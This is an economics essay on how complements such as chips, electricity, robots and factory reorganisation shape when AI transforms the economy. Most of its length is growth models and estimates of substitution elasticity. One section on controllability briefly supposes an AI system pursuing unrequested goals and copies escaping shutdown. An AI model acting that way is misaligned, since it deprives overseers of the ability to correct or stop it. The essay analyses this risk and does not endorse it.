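# How complementary technologies change the timing and controllability of transformative AI

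## General purpose technologies and the inputs they depend on

A general purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors using it. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. None of them did much on its own. An electric motor, for example, needs a power station, wires, machines built to run on it and a factory laid out to use it well. Economists call these complements, meaning inputs or technologies that make another more valuable, so that a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

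Artificial intelligence (AI) has complements too. It runs on specialised chips, which need a great deal of electricity. It needs robots, or people willing to follow its instructions, to move anything in the physical world, and laboratories to make and test the drugs it designs. How fast these inputs arrive affects when AI transforms the economy. It also affects how much control people have over AI in the meantime, since governments can count and restrict some inputs far more easily than others.

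Economists have studied the gap between a big invention and its payoff for decades, mostly with electricity and computers in mind.

### Why progress can come too late

The standard account comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. The paper gives a general purpose technology three characteristics. It is pervasive, meaning that a wide range of sectors can use it as an input. It is technologically dynamic, meaning that it keeps getting better or cheaper. And it has "innovational complementarities", meaning that when the core technology improves, research and development in the sectors using it becomes more productive.

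The last mark, innovational complementarity, is the most important in their theory. Write *z* for the quality of the core technology, *T* for the technical level of a sector that uses it, and *V*(*z*, *T*) for that sector's return. Innovational complementarity means that ∂²*V*/∂*z*∂*T* is positive, so a user gains more from improving its own technology when the core technology is better. A more advanced user will also pay more for a better core technology, which gives the producer a reason to improve it.

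Complementary technologies can encourage investment in each other, but they can also leave firms waiting for each other to invest. Suppose a chip designer and a machine builder can each spend 10 on an improvement. If both spend, each earns 15, for a gain of 5. If only one spends, that firm earns 6, for a loss of 4, and the other earns nothing. Each will therefore invest only if it expects the other to, so it is a stable outcome for both to wait, even though both would be better off investing together.

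A second problem remains even when everyone expects progress. The chip designer pays the whole cost of a better chip but gets only part of the benefit, because some goes to customers. Customers face the same problem, because their inventions enlarge the market for chips and so help every other chip user. Each side therefore invests less than would be best for all of them together, a result Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called "too little, too late".

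### How American factories electrified

Economists' most common example is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David described it in 1990, when many people were wondering why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1900 electricity still supplied about 10% of the power in American manufacturing, and its share did not reach 80% until 1930, according to Damron's *Gains from factory electrification*. Productivity was also slow to respond. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that for about three decades manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year.

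Electricity supply caused part of the delay. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914 to 1917, once companies had built large central plants and connected their networks. But cheap power was not enough, because existing factories had been designed around steam. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it, and the walls had to be strong enough to support the shafts.

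At first, factory owners put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. Next came "group drive", in which each of several motors turned its own section of shafting for a cluster of machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change, which ended with a separate motor on each machine, or "unit drive". The gains went far beyond fuel savings, because a firm could arrange machines in the order of the work once they needed only a wire. It could also put up a light single-storey building, move materials straight through it, and alter one department without stopping the rest.

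Owners didn't do this in 1900, mostly because they already had factories that worked. David blamed "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", in a passage that the newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT* reprints. For any comparison with AI, it matters that the missing complement was a new factory building rather than an invention. Electric motors had been on sale for years, but owners did not yet have a good reason to knock down their old buildings.

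Electricity raised productivity, but it probably doesn't account for the whole surge of the 1920s, and its share is hard to measure. David and Wright show that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. They also stress a second cause, the rising cost of labour. War and then legislation cut off mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so firms had strong reasons to hire more carefully and use labour better. National figures cannot separate the two causes, but Damron's study of individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 gives more direct evidence. Those that electrified gained in productivity and output relative to those that did not.

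### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this pattern into a claim about measurement, which they call the productivity J-curve. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2019) quotes, they write that general purpose technologies require "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments" and a rethinking of how firms organise production. Intangible investments include retraining staff, redesigning a process or cleaning up a company's data.

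Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign how it operates. Sales fall by 10% and the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten people have produced a better way of working, but the statistics don't count it as output. Some years later, the firm sells 20% more than it did at the start, with the same staff. Measured productivity has risen sharply, but part of the rise is the return on an investment that nobody recorded. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

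*Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, summarises the evidence on adoption. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found a dip and later rise in productivity in data on firms that had invested in information technology. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, describes a similar pattern in an earlier growth model. In the model, each new general purpose technology brings a period of slow growth or even falling output while complementary inputs accumulate, then faster growth once there are enough of them.

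The J-curve is a risky argument because a technology that will never produce gains also looks disappointing in its early years. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of electronic medical records that shows both outcomes. Hospitals in cities with many health-technology workers cut their costs after several years. Hospitals that bought the systems without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years later and had gained little. An early dip is therefore weak evidence of a later rise, and it is better to check whether the complements are becoming available.

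### Whether generative AI fits the description

Generative AI models produce text, computer code, images and similar output in response to a request. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI with three older inventions. The light bulb made work easier, but it stopped adding to growth once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo continued to add to growth because it improved and other people kept inventing uses for it. The compound microscope raised the productivity of research itself. The paper concludes that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

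*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a 2026 paper by the same economists, returns to the question with newer figures. Estimates of adoption vary widely with the firms surveyed. A representative Census Bureau survey found about 17% of American firms using some form of AI in March 2026, while a McKinsey survey weighted towards large corporations found 88% in November 2025. Half of American workers had used AI at work by late 2025, but only 13% used it daily. Continual improvement is easier to show. A $349 graphics processor performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. The paper's examples of further inventions are chat interfaces, coding agents that edit files by themselves, and software that connects models to robots.

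Most of those inventions are software built around a model, which is about the cheapest kind of complement. There is much less evidence of the costlier kind, in which firms reorganize around the technology as factories once did, and Baily and colleagues treat it as an open question. Their 2025 paper cites a McKinsey finding that 80% of companies using generative AI had seen no tangible effect on overall earnings. They also note that engineers had the fundamentals of modern computing by the end of the 1940s, some fifty years before the productivity surge that economists attribute to information technology.

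Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes*, argue that AI is not a general purpose technology. They distinguish a technology that has many uses from one that is widely used, and they put AI in the first group. In 2017 no more than 3% of American firms were using or even testing any of the AI techniques in a government survey. They also argue that AI has close substitutes, since a person or older software can usually do the same job. They prefer to describe AI as a large technical system, like a telephone network, made up of algorithms, computing power, data and the setting in which the system works. Progress in one part often depends on progress in the others.

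Vannuccini and Prytkova's adoption figures are badly out of date, because generative AI spread after they wrote. Even the lower of the two 2026 estimates is several times higher than any figure they had. Their worry about shallow use has held up better, given how few workers use AI every day. Their point about systems is useful whichever label one prefers. In the electrification story, the delay came mainly from users, who had to rebuild. They argue that for AI the delay comes mainly from suppliers, who have to obtain hardware, data and skilled people before they have a product to sell. Both kinds of delay can apply, since chips and electricity can limit how much AI there is, while robots, laboratories and the habits of firms limit how much anyone benefits from it.

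An analysis shouldn't rely too heavily on the label "general purpose technology." David and Wright were already complaining in 1999 that lists of these technologies had grown so long that the concept might be getting out of hand.

### Three dates that people confuse

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation group METR, finds that as of November 2026 the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person around 50 minutes. METR's newer test suite adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according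 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models' judgment lags behind their coding. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

Test results like these are evidence about when a capability exists, meaning that some system can do the task. The date when someone can use that capability to do serious harm is different, and it depends on who has access and what else the harm requires. A third date is when AI becomes transformative, meaning that its effects on the economy and society are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. That requires complements across most of the economy.

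Arguments about AI often confuse when a capability appears, when someone can first use it to cause harm, and when it transforms the economy. Predicting mass unemployment within the year because a model passed a hard test treats a capability as a transformation. A less obvious mistake is to conclude that there are decades left to prepare for dangerous uses because factories took forty years to electrify. Electrification took that long because thousands of firms had to rebuild. A criminal group planning a single attack needs only the complements for that attack, which may be as little as a laptop or as much as a working laboratory, and doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

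Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that whether advanced AI will transform society at all is "analytically prior" to whether the transformation will help or harm. That is right for the debate they describe, between people who expect radical change and people who doubt it, but it doesn't hold for harm in general, because AI could contribute to a catastrophe in an economy it had barely changed.

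### Two senses of controllability

Controllability is how far people can see, limit, stop or reverse the development and use of AI. It includes both control over who builds and uses AI and control over the AI system itself. A government has some of the first kind if it knows which companies are training large models and can refuse a licence, and a company has some if it can close a customer's account. The second kind depends on whether the system does what its operators intend, and whether they can correct it or shut it down when it doesn't. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) refers to this second kind when it describes work on the risk of "loss of control of frontier AI systems".

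Either kind of control can fail while the other holds. A model that perfectly obeys a terrorist is under control in the second sense, and its obedience is what makes it dangerous. Conversely, regulators could inspect every data centre and approve every user while a system in one of those data centres pursues a goal that nobody asked for.

Scarce inputs do not affect supervision of AI developers and control of their models equally. A shortage of chips reduces the number of organisations that can train a leading model, which makes them easier to supervise, but it does not make their models easier to control. Electricity comes closer to helping with both, since cutting the power to a building stops any system running there, regardless of who owns it or how it behaves. This works only if the operators notice the problem in time and no copy of the system is running elsewhere.

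## Why the scarcest input sets the pace of growth

A shortage of chips, electricity or robots hurts the economy more when firms can't easily replace the missing input. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the price of computing falls by 10% relative to wages. If firms then use about 5% more computing relative to labour, the elasticity is 0.5, and if they use about 20% more, it is 2. When the elasticity is below one, firms spend a smaller share of their budget on the input that has become cheaper, because they have little use for more of it without more of the other inputs.

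The usual way to put this into a model is the constant-elasticity production function. With two groups of tasks it is

*Y* = [*a* · *X*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−*a*) · *X*₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is total output, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the amounts of each group of tasks that get done, *a* is the weight of the first group, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ both start at 1, *Y* starts at 1, and *a* is the share of spending that goes to the first group.

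Suppose AI makes tasks with a weight of 0.9 ten times more productive and leaves the rest unchanged. At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents equal −1, so the bracket is 0.9/10 + 0.1 = 0.19, and output is 1/0.19, or about 5.3 times its old level. At an elasticity of 1, the formula divides by zero, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is *X*₁^0.9 · *X*₂^0.1, which gives about 7.9 times the old output. At an elasticity of 2, output is about 8.7 times its old level.

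| Elasticity | Tasks improve tenfold | Hundredfold | Infinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | no limit |
| 2 | 8.7 | 83 | no limit |

If the elasticity is 0.5 and productivity in the improved tasks becomes infinite, the term 0.9/*X*₁ falls to zero and output levels off at 1/0.1, or ten times its starting level. If the elasticity is 1 or 2, output has no ceiling. When the elasticity is below one, the tasks that failed to improve are weak links because nothing else can replace them, so they hold back total output.

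Elasticities of substitution of 0.5, 1 and 2 give fairly similar results after a tenfold improvement in one input and differ widely only when the improvement is enormous, so the elasticity is hard to judge from ordinary economic data.

### From a rubber seal to a theory of automation

The modern version of the idea comes from Michael Kremer's "O-ring theory" of 1993. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the name to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after its rubber O-ring seals turned brittle in record cold at launch and leaked. Kremer's model multiplies together the quality of each step in making a product. If a product takes ten steps and workers get each one right 95% of the time, only 60% of the products work. Perfecting nine of the steps raises this to 95%, and further work on those nine cannot raise it higher.

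*The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones 2007; theory published in 2011) uses the idea that inputs are complements to help explain why the richest countries have more than 50 times the income per person of the poorest. When inputs are complements, trouble at one point in a production chain can cut output sharply. Firms also buy from each other, so the damage spreads. Unreliable electricity hurts the steelmaker, then the toolmaker who buys the steel, then the farmer who needs the tools.

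In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to AI, which they treated as the latest stage in a long history of automation. AI might in principle replace researchers and make growth explode, but, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result, the sectors that are hard to improve still limit growth. Economists call the underlying effect Baumol's cost disease. As manufactured goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to services like nursing and teaching, so slow progress there increasingly holds back overall growth.

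That 2019 model was theoretical. It held the productivity of people and machines at each task constant and assumed a path of automation. It could show that weak links might matter a lot, but not how much they had mattered so far.

### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to supply the numbers. The paper is a draft, and they warn that its figures may change. The figures below come from the 29 March 2026 version, except where a later source has newer ones.

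Their model divides production into tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, but within each task people and machines are perfect substitutes. A firm can't replace bookkeeping with welding, but it can have either a person or a machine do the bookkeeping, and it picks whichever costs less. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and handles 20 invoices in that time, at $1.50 each, while a machine costs $20 an hour and handles ten, at $2 each. The firm keeps the clerk until the machine can handle a little over 13 invoices an hour.

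On the day of the switch the firm saves almost nothing, since the two costs are nearly equal. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the clerk would not have. Jones and Tonetti derive a simple equation from this, in which growth in total factor productivity (the output growth that added capital and labour don't explain) equals a baseline plus an automation boost. The baseline is how fast people improve at their tasks, plus other gains. The boost is how much faster machines improve than people, multiplied by capital's share of income.

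To estimate the gap, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks, which no statistical agency records. They considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but instead used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. The tool listed 100 or more tasks essential to each industry, all of which people could in principle do and which existed both in 1950 and today. It also estimated what fraction of each task machines were doing at ten-year intervals. Jones and Tonetti then averaged these estimates across tasks. Their published prompt for the car industry mentions "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version.

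By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing. In the computer industry, the rate was 4.2%.

Jones and Tonetti also need to assume that the tasks firms automate next tend to be those where labour is expensive. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are good at things people find hard, such as long calculations, but bad at things people do without thinking, such as walking. With this assumption, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. They put people's own improvement at about zero, excluding gains from rising education, which the official data had already counted separately. To illustrate this, they ask how much better a graduate today would be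 at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

They then simulate the same period with machines improving as quickly as they really did, but with firms able to use them only for the tasks that machines were already doing in 1950. In this simulation, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 disappears, or 1.0 percentage point out of 1.2 a year.

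As in the worked example, when machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become so cheap that they hardly figure in total costs, and further improvement is worth very little. In the frozen economy, where machines take on no new tasks, capital's share of income falls to almost nothing, while the actual figure in 2023 was 42%. Growth came mostly from using machines for new tasks.

The estimated loss of growth is much larger for the whole economy than for single industries. Freezing automation in 1987 removes at least half of later productivity growth in car making, retail and software, but only 20% in computers. Much of the gap between the economy-wide and industry results arises because the industry freeze starts later, which leaves less time for losses to build up. Jones and Tonetti also assume that inventors would have improved machines at the same rate even if firms could not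 have used them for anything new, which they acknowledge is doubtful.

The 87% estimate is fairly robust to changes in the elasticity, dropping to 57% at 0.1 and rising above 100% at 0.5, where productivity would have fallen. It is more sensitive to how automation is measured. If Deep Research overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and the method can no longer show that freezing automation would have slowed productivity growth much. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, which would reveal random error but not a consistent bias in the tool or its sources.

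### Two simulated futures

In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti model research as using automated tasks, so that better machines help produce the ideas behind still better machines. They then simulate two futures that differ in how fast machines improve.

In one scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of private business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a set of slides from May, raises the 13% to 15%. Whether machines eventually do every task or people always have to do 3% of them makes no visible difference to these paths for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, and otherwise falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

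In the other future, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the March draft, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. With the newer figures, growth reaches 13% in 2040. This simulation begins in 2020 with growth already above 4%, about twice the American average since 1870, so its dates are better read as years after the start of such a break with the past, whenever that might be. Infinite income is also a product of the mathematics. It means that nothing left in the model can slow growth, partly because the model has no limit on land, minerals or energy.

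Even in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, the growth explosion takes about 40 years. They attribute the delay to weak links, since output is limited by the shrinking set of tasks that only people can do. Jones adds that the risks may arrive before the gains.

### Why infinite software would add about 2%

An example of theirs makes the same point without any forecasting. Software is about 2% of American GDP. Suppose every firm could have unlimited software of the kind it now uses, free. Jones and Tonetti show that when tasks with a share *s* of spending become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

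(1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

With *s* at 0.02 and an elasticity of 0.5, this is 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. At an elasticity of 0.3, the value the March draft uses everywhere else, the gain is less than 1%. The gains are small because other inputs still limit output. A hospital with perfect scheduling software still has the same number of nurses and beds, and a builder with perfect design software still has to pour the concrete.

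This calculation covers only the tasks that software does today. If AI lets software take over work that people do now, *s* has to be larger. Jones and Tonetti therefore also consider AI that does half of all paid work, equal to a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives a gain of about 19%.

That figure assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, with no extra machines, the same production function would give a gain of about 48%. Displaced lawyers won't all become good electricians, so the actual gain for a given elasticity is probably between the two figures. The limit on growth depends partly on how fast people can move to the tasks where workers are scarce.

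### Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI

Almost everything above depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks being well below one. Jones and Tonetti offer two grounds for this. First, the many studies of substitution between capital and labour nearly always find values below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of past estimates that gives 0.3, and newer studies that find between 0.4 and 0.7. Second, when machines get cheaper, firms both use more of them in tasks already automated and automate new tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower still.

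Their other evidence is spending on computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and computers are everywhere. Yet the share of income that goes to computers as a form of capital has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a rising share of their money on it as it got cheaper. The share did rise in the late 1990s, from 3.7%, and it also depends on how many new uses firms find for computers, so it doesn't cleanly measure how easily computing replaces other inputs. But such a large fall while prices collapsed is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of substitution above one.

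Neither argument comes from data on AI, and attempts to find more direct evidence have had little success. In 2025 Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI estimated how easily remote work, which AI might soon do, could replace on-site work. His optimistic estimate of this elasticity of substitution was 10, and his pessimistic one was 0.5. If the remote workforce grew a thousandfold, output would rise 300-fold with an elasticity of 10 and between 1.5- and 3-fold with one of 0.5.

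*Comment on Barnett 2025* explains why neither the high estimate nor the low one is reliable. The high estimate comes mainly from the pandemic, when about a third of the workforce switched to remote work. The tasks that moved were the easiest to do remotely, so their success is weak evidence about the rest, and government stimulus was propping up output at the time. The low estimate comes from a guess about how consumers in developing countries respond to food prices.

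The comment also argues that even a correct measurement today could mislead. Suppose an economy has an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, each using some remote work and some on-site work. Customers can easily switch between the two firms' products, so the overall elasticity starts at about 10. As remote work becomes almost free, accounting gets cheap and expands until it is limited by the small amount of on-site work it can't do without. The overall elasticity then drops below one. In one version of this economy, output stalls at 2.3 times its starting level, while in another with nearly the same starting elasticity, it still rises about 50-fold. Economists could not tell the two versions apart from current data.

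So an elasticity below one seems likely for changes as large as those people expect from AI, but its exact value is close to a guess, and the predicted growth depends heavily on it. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July blog post about a later version of the paper, gives the elasticity as 0.2, down from 0.3 in March. Conversable Economist reports Jones's estimate that AI could replace half of all economic inputs and raise GDP by only 19%. The formula above gives the same 19% gain with an elasticity of 0.2, but with 0.3 the gain would be 35%, and with 0.5 GDP would double.

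### Working around a scarce input

Another criticism accepts that weak links limit growth but doubts that people will leave them unaddressed. In the model, new ideas raise machines' productivity across all tasks at once. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that firms have a strong incentive to aim research at the tasks that hold them back. If nurses are scarce and expensive, a device that saves nurses' time will earn more than another scheduling program.

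In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia reach a similar conclusion with a formal model in which machines improve at a task as they accumulate data on it. When tasks are complements, investors direct more capital to the tasks with little data, so those catch up and automation eventually covers every task. A low elasticity of substitution therefore makes a shortage more damaging but also gives investors a stronger incentive to end it.

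Jones and Tonetti have a partial answer, though not in these terms. Inventors have always had reasons to work on the expensive tasks, and the paper assumes that firms tend to automate those tasks next. The historical rate of about 2% a year already reflects that effort. Directed research would change the forecast only if AI made it more effective than it has been.

Firms can also reorganise so that they no longer need a task. For example, fully electrified factories didn't need anyone to oil or align overhead shafts. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for better methods within a task, as when a farmer goes from tilling by hand to an ox and plough and then to a satellite-guided tractor, but its list of tasks is fixed. They say a version with new kinds of goods gave many of the same predictions. They told Deep Research, however, to include only tasks that firms performed both in 1950 and today,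 so their measurement can't show how much growth came from dropping tasks altogether. This omission is probably the model's weakest point as a guide to the long run, but factories took decades to rebuild around electricity, so reorganisation is a poor reason to expect fast growth soon.

Coey also objects to the model's assumption that either a person or a machine does each task, so better computers never make people better at the tasks they still do. In practice, an electrician might use AI to diagnose a fault in an old building and finish in half the time. If AI helps people with the weak-link tasks, productivity in those tasks grows faster than the 0.5% a year that Jones and Tonetti assume, a figure they chose by introspection.

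### Whether the past rate of automation will hold

Bayesian Investor thinks that how soon machines can do the remaining human tasks matters far more than the argument over elasticity, because a task stops being a weak link when a machine takes it over. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth depends on, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

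The argument for a break with the past is that AI systems carry over what they learn from one task to another, while earlier machines each did one job. The paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the newest national figures were showing signs of productivity gains from AI, after earlier figures had not. Coey adds that AI may change how research turns effort into ideas, a relationship the model takes from the past.

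Part of Jones's reply is that American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, each of which must have looked like a break with the past too. He also points to self-driving cars, which were still spreading more than 20 years after a famous race between robot cars in 2005. His other example is radiology. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

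These examples show that a machine can be good at the central task of a job for years before it can do the whole job. They are weaker evidence about AI that can also learn the other parts, and rapid progress on long software tasks gives some reason to expect such AI for work at a computer. There is much less evidence for physical work, and a forecast of 30% growth requires AI that can do both kinds of work.

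Bayesian Investor also expects weak links to remain after 2030, with energy replacing human labour as the constraint. A low elasticity would then still matter after machines had learned every human task, because the production function works the same way whether the scarce input is electricians or electricity. Jones and Tonetti's fast future leaves this out because its machines need only investment to multiply. Real machines would also need chips and power stations, and the time it takes to build those would limit growth even with no human tasks left.

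## Computing power in AI research

AI research may be the first kind of work in which chips are scarcer than people. Most of it happens at a computer, so AI systems can take over a growing share. But these systems run on chips, and their ideas still need to be tested, which also takes chips.

### Four uses for the same chips

The best-known use of compute is the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. Running the finished model, called inference, also uses compute each time a customer sends a request. A lab can also use the model for research, having it write code and propose changes to its successor. Labs also need compute for experiments, in which they train many smaller or unfinished models to find out which ideas work.

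In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, according to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic training data and models that they never released. Experiments make up a somewhat smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

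Until recently, labs used very little compute to run AI as a researcher. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on the share itself, but a 100-fold increase means it started at 1% or less. The share has probably kept rising. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that coding-agent usage by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month.

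Labs can move many of their chips from one use to another, which makes a shortage less severe. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers at the end of 2025, it could have roughly doubled its research compute. But it could have done that only once, and it would have lost revenue that helps pay for chips.

### Adding researchers without adding chips

If AI became as good as human researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed, a lab could run a very large number of AI researchers, and their discoveries would let it run even more on the same chips. Some people expect this loop to cause a "software-only intelligence explosion". Sceptics reply that the new researchers would spend their time waiting for chips on which to test their ideas.

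Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this dispute into a question about the elasticity of substitution. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

*Ȧ* = *θ* · *A*^*φ* · *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the compute for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labour, human or AI. *F* is the same constant-elasticity function as before, applied to *K* and *L*, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* determines whether further progress gets easier or harder as algorithms improve, and *λ*, which is at most one, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, *L* grows with *A*, because better algorithms let each chip run more AI researchers.

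Suppose compute and labour have equal weight in *F*, and labour rises a thousandfold while compute stays the same. Research effort then rises about 270-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 2, about 32-fold if it is 1, and slightly less than twofold if it is 0.5.

The condition for explosive growth depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above one, growth explodes when *φ* + *λ* exceeds one, which earlier studies of research productivity found possible but far from certain. If it is below one, growth explodes only when *φ* alone exceeds one. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers would eventually have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

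### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how four firms had responded to changing prices. They collected 27 yearly observations, covering DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They took wages from financial statements where possible and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, and chip rental prices and training compute from Epoch AI.

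Compute got much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the two are good substitutes, firms should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. In their baseline specification, Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution as the slope of a line relating the logarithm of compute per researcher to the logarithm of the price of researchers relative to compute. Their estimate is 2.58, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes.

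Their other specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models of the day, so it replaces the amount of research compute with the number of such experiments it can support. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

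The same facts can give an elasticity above or below 1, depending on whether it is measured in compute or in experiments. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a lab responds by using four times as much compute per researcher. Measured in compute, the elasticity is 2. If leading models have also become eight times larger, each full-size experiment now costs four times as much relative to wages, and the lab can run only half as many per researcher. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is 0.5.

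Neither specification is clearly right. Adding the size of the leading models to the regression completely changed the estimate, which counts against the baseline, because the estimate shouldn't have changed much if raw compute were the correct measure. But the data for the frontier version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the frontier estimate badly wrong.

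The one-third figure also seems inconsistent with the later estimate by Denain and Wu, which implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs that year. The two sources may separate research from training differently. A wrong ratio would not affect the regression estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the regression absorbs any constant multiple. If labs have steadily shifted compute towards experiments, both regression estimates are wrong.

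Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. The frontier estimate stayed near or below zero every time. The baseline estimate stayed above one except when they calculated compute prices differently, which lowered it to 0.89. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, but it falls below one, the threshold for a software-only explosion to be plausible in their model. The evidence for easy substitution is therefore weaker than the headline figure of 2.58 suggests.

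### What would settle the question

How much computing power limits AI research depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a lab can test an idea at a thousandth of full size and trust the result, it can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. A fixed reduction of this kind doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conclusions, but AI researchers would weaken the bottleneck if they kept getting better at predicting from small tests. Lab staff do report trouble making these predictions. Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

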